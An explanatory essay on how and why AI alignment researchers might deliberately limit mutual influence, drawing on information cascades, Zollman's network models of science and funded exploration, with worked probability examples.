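# Engineering Independence Among AI Alignment Researchers

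## What engineered independence is and why alignment researchers seek it

Engineered independence is any deliberate measure that keeps researchers from influencing one another's beliefs or choices, at least for a time. In AI alignment, some researchers and funders practise it because they fear that the field will settle on a few ideas before anyone has properly tried the others. The measures range from an hour alone with a blank document to a policy of keeping most results inside one institute. Several of them need a justification because they slow the exchange of ideas, and scientists ordinarily value that exchange.

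### A field that disagrees about its problem

Alignment researchers study how to build and deploy AI so that it follows what people intend, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. This definition, from the UK AI Security Institute's announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, is broad enough to cover people who agree on little else. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings researchers give the word. For some, a system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others call a system misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends. A third group worries about takeover, in which a very capable system pursues its own aims and hides them until nobody can stop it. Work that helps with one of these concerns can worsen another. Making a language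 model less prone to invent facts improves reliability and may reduce misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, so someone who fears takeover may object to it.

Some doubt the whole enterprise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) calls for scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of the alternatives forgone by pursuing its technical approaches.

Alignment researchers already disagree a lot, which makes it less obvious why anyone would want to engineer more disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, and their responses suggest one answer. They were more divided than McLean had expected. For example, seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four thought it would be quite different. Yet four of the 17 also complained that too many people in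 the field take their views from a handful of leading figures. Both can be true if a few people disagree and the rest follow them. The interviews can't show how common this deference is. McLean chose the sample partly for its range of opinion and asked people to answer from their own model of the world without deferring to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than their daily work would.

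Shared views matter because they can produce shared mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the problem with ten safeguards that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten, and nine of the ten add no protection. The paper also compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concludes that the techniques have many failure modes in common.

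They are about techniques rather than people, so the case for engineered independence also depends on the claim that researchers who start from the same assumptions tend to build safeguards that fail when those assumptions are wrong. This claim is plausible, and at least one large funder has accepted it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies a $7.5 million grant partly by the need for "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods stop scaling.

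### The four practices

The first practice, which newcomers encounter early, is forming one's own view before absorbing the consensus. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda describes receiving this advice when he entered the field. The goal is an inside view, a position one can defend from one's own model of the problem without relying on who else holds it. The opposite is deference, adopting a belief because others hold it. Nanda's exercise is to take a blank document and spend a timed hour writing out the case for AI safety being the most important problem to work on, then add counter-arguments to every step that feels doubtful. He recommends this with reservations, because he thinks the average opinion of several well-informed people may well be more accurate than his own, and he would spend at most 5% of his effort on forming views for the sake of the community's health.

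Funders can also pay people to pursue their own research agendas alone. An agenda is a connected programme of work based on one view of the problem and how to solve it. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a typical grant of $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research, to help him move from theoretical computer science. Shimi later ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment agendas.

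The third practice is organised attack on research agendas. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* sets out a plan to break down promising agendas and find specific holes in them by drafting "safety case sketches". Each sketch outlines the argument that a system built according to the agenda would be safe. This is a form of engineered independence because it gives someone the job of looking for faults, whatever the agenda's supporters may have led them to believe.

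The last practice is to delay or stage disclosure by releasing results late, in parts, or all at once after separate teams have finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for longer than most, adopted a strict version. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI did this mainly because it feared that its insights might help others build more capable AI, and because it wanted to spend its time on research instead of exposition. It had also noticed that people in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, reported thinking more freely. The argument closest to engineered independence appears late in the update and receives little weight. It is that solitary or isolated people have often done the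 early work in a science, perhaps because they don't constantly have to translate a new idea into everyone else's language.

### Four meanings of "independent"

People use "independent" for at least four different conditions, and a practice may supply one of them without the others.

When funders call research independent, they usually mean that the researchers have a separate employer. OpenAI's grant went to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the recipients do not work for OpenAI. The company says its money has no influence on who gets selected. UK AISI reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, and that the 101 shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's team to refine their plans and their explanations of how the research would help. The fund made 60 awards. The same team advised on all of them, for good reasons,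 but shared advice can make researchers' ideas more alike. The fellowship for outside researchers that OpenAI (2026) announced in April shapes the research more directly, because the company names the priority areas.

Two researchers have separate beliefs when neither holds a view because the other does. They can work for the same employer and eat lunch together every day, as long as each can still tell which opinions they took from someone else. Nanda tries to do this by distinguishing what he believes based on his own judgment from what he believes after taking other people's views into account.

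Beliefs can be separate in this sense and still be wrong for the same reason. Two people in different rooms who read the same ten papers will each reach a conclusion without consulting the other, but a mistake in the papers will mislead both. They lack separate evidence, meaning observations gathered so that an error in one set does not carry over into the other. Anthropic and OpenAI moved some way towards this in 2025, when each ran alignment tests on the other's models, so that a second company's tests could catch what the developer's own had missed. Reviewing a finished document provides less separate evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the company's models, was released with two reviews, one by Anthropic colleagues and one by METR, an outside organisation. METR's reviewers did not work for Anthropic, but they were responding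 to the same report.

Independence can also mean a lack of communication, which most of the mathematical models vary. In practice, communication is seldom cut off completely, and it is often cut off in only one direction. MIRI's policy stopped outsiders from seeing its results, but its staff could still read everyone else's. They could also talk freely with each other, so their views could still converge.

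### How a group loses evidence it already has

In an information cascade, people sensibly follow earlier announcements one after another, so their own evidence never reaches the group. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman's 2025 survey of how the pattern of contacts in a group affects what its members believe, gives an example. A bag holds red and blue marbles, and people are rewarded for correctly saying which colour is more common. Each person draws three marbles in private. They announce their answers in a fixed order, so each hears the earlier answers but doesn't see the earlier draws.

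The first three people say "red". The fourth has drawn two blues and a red, and would say "blue" without hearing the others. But the first person had only their own three marbles to go on, so at least two of those must have been red. Together, the two draws contain either three marbles of each colour or four reds and two blues. Blue leads in neither case, so the first announcement is enough to make the fourth person say "red". The second and third announcements add little, because the people who made them would also have said "red" if they had drawn two blues and a red.

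Adding numbers to the example shows how much evidence a group can lose. Suppose the bag is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and each person draws three marbles, putting each one back before the next draw. Most of the three will be red 20 times out of 27 if the bag is mostly red, and 7 times out of 27 if it is mostly blue, so the first "red" moves the odds to 20 to 7 in favour of red. If the second person draws two blues and a red, those odds halve to 10 to 7, which still favours red. Now suppose the first person drew two reds and a blue, and the other three each drew two blues and a red. Together they have seen seven blues and five reds, which makes it 4 to 1 that the bag is mostly blue. Yet all four say "red", because the first person's evidence decided the answer and the others' evidence, which would have reversed it, never reached the group.

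On these numbers, drawing three blues would still lead the third person to say "blue", so Zollman slightly overstates the case in having them say "red" whatever they draw. From the sixth person onwards, even three blues would not break the run, and the announcements no longer carry any evidence.

Everyone in the example does the best they can with what they hear, and nobody is careless or biased. Zollman reports that in laboratory versions of the game, groups largely waste evidence as the theory predicts, although some people stick to their own draw and so help everyone after them. Nanda gives an equivalent example from alignment, in which he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob wouldn't be convinced by Alice alone, but he sees that two people now believe in the problem. Charlie then sees three, though only Alice may have ever looked at the problem itself.

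The group can avoid losing evidence in two ways. It can restrict communication for a while, so that everyone writes down a colour before hearing anyone else, which in the case above gives one "red" and three "blue". Or it can communicate more, with people announcing their marbles instead of their conclusions, so that the group counts seven blues. The second method looks better where it is available, but a researcher's hunch that an approach is hopeless is harder to convey than the colours of three marbles.

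### Exploring, exploiting and transient diversity

In the marble game, everyone gets evidence without having to look for it. In research, nobody finds out whether an approach works until someone works on it, so what people believe affects what they can later learn. Exploiting means putting effort into the option that currently looks best, while exploring means trying options that look worse to learn more about them. The simplest model of this choice is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a few options have unknown success rates and people learn about an option only when someone tries it. If everyone exploits, a few unlucky early results can end all work on the better option, and no further results will correct the mistake. In another family of models, called landscape search, there are hundreds or thousands of related solutions, and a group that keeps making small improvements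 can get stuck on one that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall.

Exploration is a public good. The explorer takes an option that is probably worse, while everyone else gains the information, so people who each do what is best for themselves may explore too little. Nanda's advice on choosing an agenda partly avoids this problem. He suggests imagining ten good researchers who all believe different things, with no way to tell who is right. The balanced opinion gives each a 10% chance, but someone who picks one of the ten at random and commits to that agenda will get far more done than someone who tries to act on all ten at once.

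On this view, a community benefits from transient diversity, meaning that its members pursue different approaches long enough to test them but not forever. If this period is too short, the community may abandon a good approach because of bad luck, and if it never ends, people keep working on approaches they have good reason to drop. Zollman notes that ways of preserving diversity also delay agreement, and that some risk polarisation, a lasting split in which groups stop learning from each other's evidence. Diversity also only helps when the problem is hard, since people can solve an easy one by themselves.

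One such device is to change the communication network, which determines who sees whose results. Each researcher sees the results of most or all of the others in a dense network, but of only a few in a sparse one. If the same researchers are arranged in a ring, for example, each is in contact with only two neighbours, so news of a failure takes many steps to reach everyone.

### Three views on how much to communicate

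Some people argue that researchers should communicate less. They draw on the Zollman effect, a finding from models that a community can settle on the truth more often, though more slowly, when its members see fewer of each other's results. Misleading early results then discourage only a few people, so others keep working on the better option. A policy like MIRI's reduces this kind of sharing, whatever the reasons behind it.

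Others reply that keeping researchers ignorant of each other's work is a wasteful way to get diversity. They think researchers should communicate fully, and that if the group needs people on several approaches, a funder or research director can assign them. A funder who deliberately spreads grants across rival agendas is acting on this idea, as is an institute that pays someone to look for flaws in a favoured agenda.

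The remaining view is that people should work apart first and compare their judgements or results later, so that each person reaches their own before the others can influence it. Nanda's hour with a blank document fits this view if the writer then shows the document to someone. Its supporters think the group loses the benefit of isolation if people never share what they produced.

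## The case for sparser communication

In the marble game, a group could escape a cascade by sharing its evidence instead of its conclusions. Zollman argues that this remedy can fail when people have to collect the evidence themselves. In the model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), scientists report every result honestly and nobody misreads a result they hear about, yet the community is more likely to end up with the better method if its members hear about fewer results.

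In the opening example, four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with the standard one. They already understand the standard treatment, so further work on it won't tell them which is better. Their credences (the probabilities they assign to the new treatment being better) are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is best, so only the last two try the new one. It really is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Given that it is better, both would get such a result 16% of the time. After the four share their results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All of them now prefer the standard treatment, so nobody tries the new one again.

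If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another experiment and had another chance to find out that the treatment works. Zollman calls this a toy example and draws no general lesson from it, which is why he turned to simulations.

### How the model works

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the model in 1998 and compared it to African farmers deciding whether to switch to a new seed. It is a bandit problem in which researchers choose between two methods. They all know that method A succeeds half the time. Method B is new, and in the version in Weatherall's *Introduction to Network Epistemology* (2025), its success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. The researchers know e but not which rate is the true one. In the simulations, B is the better method.

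Each researcher starts with a random credence between 0 and 1 that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and the rest use A. All of them then use Bayes' rule to update their credences on their own results and those of their neighbours in the communication network.

The updating rule is simple. Suppose someone sees k successes in n trials of B. If B is the better method, the probability of that result is

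C(n, k) × (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among n trials. If B is the worse method, the two success rates swap places. Dividing one probability by the other cancels C(n, k) and leaves

((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n).

The researcher multiplies their odds that B is better by this factor. The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so nine successes and seven failures have the same effect as two successes and no failures. When e is 0.05, each success multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number.

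Researchers in the model update only on results. Someone who sees a neighbour give up on B doesn't infer that the neighbour must have had bad news from elsewhere. This simplification matters because researchers who made such inferences could work out some of what their neighbours had heard, and a sparse network would then keep less information from them.

Every one of Zollman's runs ended in either failure or success. A run fails when everyone uses A, because A's results give no information about B and nobody will ever go back to B. It succeeds when every credence passes 0.9999.

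The model doesn't support complete isolation. As Weatherall points out, a researcher working alone fails more than half the time. Half of all lone researchers start below 0.5 and never try B, and some of the others have bad luck and stop. A group does better because some members start out optimistic and the others can learn from them. For people who care most about accuracy, Zollman recommends limiting information without cutting the network into separate pieces.

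### A worked example

In one example, six researchers sit in a ring in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan, Eva, Finn, with Finn also next to Ana. B succeeds 55% of the time, and anyone who tries it does so ten times per round. Ana, Ben and Eva start above 0.5 and try it. Ana and Ben are a little unlucky and get four successes each, while Eva gets five. Together, the three have 13 successes in 30 trials, so 2k − n is −4 and the factor is (0.55/0.45)^(−4), or about 0.45.

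| Researcher | Successes with B | Credence before | Credence after, if everyone sees everything | Credence after, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Carla | did not try B | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Dan | did not try B | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Eva | 5 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Finn | did not try B | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

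If everyone sees all 30 trials, even Eva's credence drops from 0.65 to about 0.45, and no one tests B again. In the ring, Eva's neighbours are Dan and Finn, who didn't try B, so her only evidence is her own five successes and five failures. These cancel out, and she keeps testing B. If she gets six successes in the next round, Dan's credence rises to 0.53 and he starts testing B as well. But there is a one in ten chance that she gets three successes or fewer, which would make her stop.

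The ring's advantage in the first round is large. With full sharing, the researchers lose B immediately if their thirty trials yield 13 successes or fewer, which happens about 14% of the time when a method works 55% of the time. The ring loses B immediately only if Eva gets three successes or fewer in her ten trials and Ana and Ben get eight or fewer in their twenty. The chance of both is just over 1%. The gap over a whole run is much smaller, because the ring stays exposed to bad luck for many more rounds.

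### What the simulations showed

Zollman compared three networks. The cycle is a ring like the one in the example. The wheel is a cycle in which one member also exchanges results with everyone else. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. He ran each network 10,000 times at a range of sizes, up to about a dozen people. At every size he studied, the cycle found the better method most often, the wheel came next and the complete network came last.

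The size of the gap depends on the settings. For example, when ten researchers each run 1,000 trials per round and B is better by only a tenth of a percentage point, the cycle succeeds in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%. Zollman warns against taking the absolute success rates seriously.

The wheel is included because of a result by Bala and Goyal. They proved that an infinitely long line of people who see only their immediate neighbours is certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. When they added a "royal family", a small group that everyone can see, success was no longer certain, because bad luck for the royal family could mislead the whole population at once. The complete network has no royal family and still does worse than the wheel, so these results don't show that inequality is to blame or that no one researcher or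 institute should be too prominent.

To find out which features of a network affect its success, Zollman examined every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. Denser networks failed more often. The only other measure that clearly improved the prediction was clustering, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also linked to each other. Networks with less clustering did better. Success did not correlate with how unequally the links were distributed.

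He also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results with B, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete network. When only one person was still trying B, the chance that this person gave up by the next round and nobody took over was almost three times as high in the complete network. Either network produces only one new set of results in that round, so the difference comes from the credences people already have. In the complete network these are closer to 0.5, where a little evidence against B is enough to change someone's choice.

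Zollman saw an advantage here over an older explanation of why scientists work on different theories. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had suggested that the hope of fame leads some of them to work on theories they think are probably wrong. The scientists in Zollman's model always work on what they believe is most promising, and they make different choices because they have seen different evidence.

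### Reliability costs time

Cutting links slows the spread of correct results as well as misleading ones. The complete network needed far fewer rounds to succeed than the cycle, with the wheel in between, and the gap widened as communities grew. Larger complete networks were faster than small ones because they pooled more data in each round, but larger cycles were slower because results had further to travel.

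The same trade-off appeared among all the six-person networks. Their success rates were between 80% and 90%, and their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the community in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible links. In some comparisons, a slightly more reliable network took much longer to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes the risk of slower networks, where a few people may have the insight everyone needs long before the rest receive it.

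Zollman doesn't think there is a general answer to how much speed to give up. If getting the right result is vital, however long it takes, he would limit information. If time is short, or if people's first estimates are probably about right, he thinks a well-connected community is better.

These figures understate the drawback of sparse communication because they all come from simulations in which the new method is better. When the new method is worse, every network eventually settles on the old one, and having fewer links only delays this. A community can't know in advance whether a new method is better. If most new ideas in a field are bad, sparse communication will usually slow the community down without any benefit, and the case for it depends on the occasional good idea that would otherwise have been lost.

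### The peptic ulcer case

In 2010 Zollman gave the history of peptic ulcers as an example of this kind of failure. From the 1870s onwards, researchers had suspected both stomach acid and bacteria of causing ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. On the usual account, the field then dropped the bacterial hypothesis for about thirty years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually identified *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

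The story interests Zollman because nobody in it needs to have behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and it was reasonable to trust it over a few smaller reports. If the acid theory had been true, everyone would have praised the field for moving on. Zollman suggests that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

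But the history may not fit the model. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searches 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discusses the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appear in 145. Very little bacterial research was left for Palmer's study to stop. Many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality, so the choice was not between two options.

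Radomski and colleagues also argue that a flawed study that reaches more readers also reaches more people who might notice the flaw, a point that applies well beyond ulcers. Two other researchers had already warned about the stain, in a paper that Palmer cited. Nobody can catch a flawed study in Zollman's model, because results there can mislead only by chance and nobody checks anyone else's methods.

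This doesn't prove that fast communication was harmless. The search begins in 1943, so it doesn't explain why the hypothesis had lost support by then. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria and others had failed to reproduce their findings, and news of those failures may have spread too well. But that remains to be shown, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find. When scientists reject a good theory too early, they usually split into opposing camps, and the theory survives in one of them. For now, no clear historical case supports the claim that dense communication has led a real science to drop a good theory.

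### Stubborn beliefs as a substitute

Zollman's 2010 version of the model also removed two of the less realistic assumptions. B's success rate can be anything between 0 and 1, and researchers no longer know A's, so work on either method is now informative.

Zollman represented a person's belief about a method with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates that depends on two numbers, α and β. These act like counts of past successes and failures, and the person expects a success rate of α/(α + β). After new trials, the person adds the successes to α and the failures to β. The larger the starting numbers, the more stubborn the person is. Someone who starts with 4 and 4 expects a rate of 50%, and after eight successes in twelve trials they expect 12/20, or 60%. Someone who starts with 40 and 40 also expects 50%, but the same twelve trials only move them to 48/92, or about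 52%.

With open-minded researchers, whose starting numbers lay between 0 and 4, the cycle did best and the complete network did worst, as in 2007. Researchers can still get stuck in this version, even though nobody is working on an uninformative method. Suppose one method succeeds 80% of the time and another 75%, but a researcher expects 25% from the first and 75% from the second. The second method keeps performing as expected, so the researcher has no reason ever to try the first.

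Zollman then made the researchers more stubborn by raising the upper limit on their starting numbers. With seven researchers and a limit of 1,000, the results were much the same as before. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. Above that, the order reversed, and with very stubborn researchers the complete network was by far the best.

Stubborn people keep trying a method after a few bad results, so a well-connected community of them can share everything without dropping either option too soon. In a sparse network of stubborn people, each person needs a lot of evidence to change their mind and receives very little. After 10,000 rounds, many of these communities had still not agreed, which Zollman counted as failure because the diversity was supposed to be transient. He says the ulcer researchers might still be arguing today if they had been both stubborn and poorly informed.

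Whether fewer communication links help depends on how attached researchers already are to their own approaches. This is probably the most useful result in either version for anyone thinking of restricting communication. Cutting links protects diversity among researchers who would otherwise change direction at the first bad result, but it may only prolong disagreement among those who have built careers on rival agendas and rarely change their minds.

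Distrust can have a similar effect. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) describes simulations by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which everyone sees every result but gives less weight to results from people whose credences are far from their own. Across all their settings, about half the runs ended in polarisation, with one group convinced that B is better and the other no longer listening to it. About 40% ended in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong method. O'Connor and Weatherall caution that these shares depend on the settings they chose, but the simulations show that a community can share all its data and remain divided indefinitely.

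### How far the model reaches

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the Zollman effect matters only in a fairly small range of cases, mostly small communities facing hard problems. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports that ignorance persists to different degrees in networks of different shapes, even when their overall connectivity is the same. A funder who wanted to use the effect would therefore have to consider who talks to whom, as well as how many links there are.

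A separate line of work in economics gives the idea some support but also limits it. In *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), people act one after another and see what some of their predecessors did, as in the marble game. More connections can leave the group worse informed, because they can set off a cascade. But a network is never the best one for a given person unless that person sees all of their predecessors. So there may be good reasons to keep people from watching each other, but not to keep the person who has to decide from seeing all of them.

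Zollman's researchers also have only one question to answer and one kind of message to send. Alignment researchers disagree about which picture of the problem is right, and they can tell each other about experiments without saying which picture they favour, or the reverse. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models these two kinds of message separately. Its simulated scientists hold both the oxygen theory of combustion and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Each scientist has predictions under both theories and a degree of support for each.

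In one experiment, the world behaves as the oxygen theory predicts. Eight scientists observe how much gas a burning substance takes up, which both theories predict equally well, and eight observe how its mass changes, which tells the theories apart. When they share only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers come to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favour oxygen. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups favour oxygen. More communication helped here, and what the scientists communicated mattered as much as how many others they reached, which suggests that "less communication" is too crude a description of what a research community might change. The result is compatible with Zollman's, because in this model the scientists' beliefs can't cut off their supply of observations.

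The effect in Zollman's model depends on the assumption that researchers only ever exploit and never explore. Zollman defends this assumption for the 2010 version by arguing that tenure, grants and prizes reward present success, and that each person would rather leave the exploring to someone else. Weatherall notes that if researchers occasionally pick a method at random, or make mistakes when choosing, nobody gets locked in and the community always reaches the truth eventually, however densely it is connected. It is enough for someone to keep testing a method that they and everyone else expect to be worse.

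## The case for open sharing with assigned exploration

If one persistent tester can keep an option under consideration, a community can share all results with everyone and assign someone to test what the others have abandoned. The first argument for this arrangement is that having fewer communication links between researchers rarely helps, even in the models.

### How often fewer links help

Zollman's best-known results come from simulations in which method B is better than method A by a tenth of a percentage point. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* reruns his 2007 model over a much wider range of conditions. B succeeds between 50.1% and 70% of the time, each researcher runs from one to several thousand trials per round, and communities have 4 to 100 members. Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination and measured how far the cycle's success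 rate exceeded the complete network's.

With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each, the cycle leads the complete network by about eight percentage points at the smallest gap, by less than two when B succeeds 51% of the time, and not at all at 52.5%. Larger batches of data and larger communities also shrink the lead. With 100 researchers and the smallest gap, the cycle succeeds in every run and the complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle needs 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network needs 20. The cycle therefore takes about a hundred times as long to avoid a failure that happens in fewer than 1% of runs.

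Zollman wrote that the networks rank in the same order at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, so he may be strictly right, but at most settings they could not detect a difference between the networks.

To see why, suppose everyone sees every result, and the most optimistic researcher starts with a credence of 0.9 that B is better, or odds of 9 to 1. She gives up on B only if the shared results cut her odds by at least a factor of nine. Such results are at least nine times as likely if B is the worse method as if it is the better one. Their probability can't exceed 1 if B is worse, so the chance that she ever gives up on B when it is better is at most one in nine. Until she does, someone is still testing B.

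This limits the complete network's risk of failure, averaged over random starting credences, to about 11% with ten researchers and 1% with a hundred. The simulated risk comes close to these limits at the smallest gap, where each round moves people's beliefs only a little. When the gap is wider or the batches are larger, a single round is often decisive and usually right, so the risk is much lower. Rearranging the links among ten such researchers can therefore lower the risk by at most about 11 percentage points.

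### Less information where information is scarce

Fewer links therefore help when the methods are nearly equal, the community is small, or each round produces little data. Good evidence is scarce in all three cases, so Rosenstock and colleagues find it unintuitive to recommend that each researcher see even less of it. They would rather have people keep testing both methods longer, or have the community agree on how much data it needs before it accepts or drops a theory.

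In the earlier example of six researchers, B succeeded 55% of the time. At that rate, failures outnumber successes about 23% of the time in 30 shared trials, but less than 4% of the time in 300. A rule against dropping B before the 300th trial would protect it well from an unlucky start, and nobody would have to ignore a colleague's results. But the rule works only if someone is willing to run the other 270 trials after the first 30 have gone badly.

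Openness also helps when some members of a community want to push the rest towards a particular conclusion. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased agents try to win others over. Better-connected communities did better, presumably because honest results reached more of the people the biased agents were trying to persuade.

### Why individuals explore too little

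Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, used simulations to challenge an assumption common in writing about scientific institutions, that scientists do best when left alone. Their agents choose between a safe method that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. The risky method is better, but a single try of it yields less than the safe one about 46% of the time.

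Each of the eight agents usually picks the method with the best average payoff so far, judging by its own results and its neighbours', but with a fixed probability it explores by trying the other method. The cycle earned more on average than the complete network when agents explored little, and less when they explored more. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with exploration rates of 5% and 35% and found the same pattern, with both advantages shrinking as the better method becomes easier to recognise. So isolation is useful here largely as a substitute for exploration, and a community that explores enough is better off sharing.

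Self-interested scientists may not explore enough, however. Suppose that testing an unfashionable idea sets a researcher back three months, and that the result saves one month for each person who hears about it, including her. In an open community of eight, the test saves eight months in total, but she loses three months and saves only one. In a ring, only she and her two neighbours hear the result, so the test saves three months in total, the same amount of time it took. Open sharing makes exploration more valuable to the group but gives the explorer no more reason to do it. The case for openness therefore depends on the second half of the proposal, in which a funder or prize-giver pays someone to explore.

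### Wu and O'Connor's comparison

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) compares the main ways to keep scientists exploring several approaches. Its benchmark comes from decision theory. One person facing a bandit problem can do well by usually choosing the option that looks best and trying another with a small probability, which may fall over time. This person learns from every result while continuing to try the alternatives. Many of the mechanisms that help in network models are inefficient by comparison.

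| Mechanism | Benefit | Delay | Polarisation | Feasibility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | Useful on hard problems, small on easy ones | Large, because people go without useful data | A risk if links become too few | Low, since scientists want to share and have many ways to do it | Conflicts with the norm of sharing results |
| Stubbornness | People keep testing an option after bad results | Agreement comes later | A risk when stubborn people also have few links | Low, because such traits are hard to change | Poor reasoning, but no glaring injustice to others |
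| Confirmation bias | Useful if mild | Agreement comes later | A risk if the bias is strong | Low, for the same reason | Poor reasoning, but no glaring injustice to others |
| Funded exploration | Closest to the ideal strategy | Some effort goes to weaker options | No specific warning | Best where a few funders dominate | Explorers may earn less credit |

Wu and O'Connor suspect that limiting communication will often do more harm than good. A community would first have to know that its problem was of the hard kind, and then find a way to stop people talking. It might hold fewer conferences, publish journals more slowly or cut travel funding, but these measures would obstruct good results as well as misleading ones. They make an exception for temporary separation that lets teams check one another's work, as when four groups produced separate images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope.

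Polarisation is the more serious danger. Wu and O'Connor cite simulations by Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor in which people were more likely to engage with evidence that fit what they already believed. A mild bias made the group more accurate, because people stayed with struggling theories for longer. A stronger bias split the group into camps that listened only to evidence on their own side. Wu and O'Connor give chronic Lyme disease as a real example, where they think such a split has arguably harmed many patients.

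In other simulations by Wu, one group ignores a second group's results, but the second group uses results from both. The second group learns more reliably than it would if everyone listened to each other, because it sees all the data and the first group spends longer testing weak options. The first group may settle permanently on the worse theory. Isolation can thus improve one group's beliefs without improving the community's, and the people who learn the most may get no credit for it.

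### How a community could assign exploration

A community could copy the decision-theoretic strategy in two ways. Every researcher could spend a small share of their time on unpromising options, or a few labs could work on them permanently while everyone else pursued the favoured option. Wu and O'Connor think permanent assignment suits fields where changing direction means buying new equipment or retraining, and they suggest long-term grants for labs that would otherwise lose their funding. Computer modellers can switch topics easily, so splitting each researcher's time is more realistic for them.

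Permanent explorers take a risk on everyone else's behalf. Most of them will find that the option was as unpromising as it looked, and scientists rarely get much credit for that. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest compensating them, although they mention an older argument that the problem may partly solve itself, because fewer people work on an unpopular topic and each of them has a better chance of making the discovery.

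A protected lab also has to persuade the majority if it turns out to be right. *Challenging the consensus*, a modelling paper on groups of like-minded problem solvers, finds that small size and pressure to conform greatly hinder a minority from spreading a better solution, while trust matters little. The minority's members also need to agree with each other from the start. A long grant can support work on an idea for years without convincing anyone else, so a funder who pays for exploration should also make sure that somebody reads the results.

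Lotteries address a different problem, reviewers' tendency to favour proposals that look safe and familiar. In a typical partial lottery, reviewers reject the clearly weak applications, perhaps fund the few outstanding ones, and leave the rest to chance. Suppose 100 applications remain for 20 grants, and 80 of them follow the favoured approach. Reviewers who rank that approach highest might fund nothing else. A draw would give the other approaches four grants on average, with less than a 1% chance that they get none. But a lottery can only choose among the proposals people submit, so if researchers have all come to believe in the same approach, all 20 grants will go to it.

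Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide which unpopular idea deserves support. Wu and O'Connor recommend it especially for fields in which experts disagree about what is promising, but they admit that it can't guarantee the right amount of exploration.

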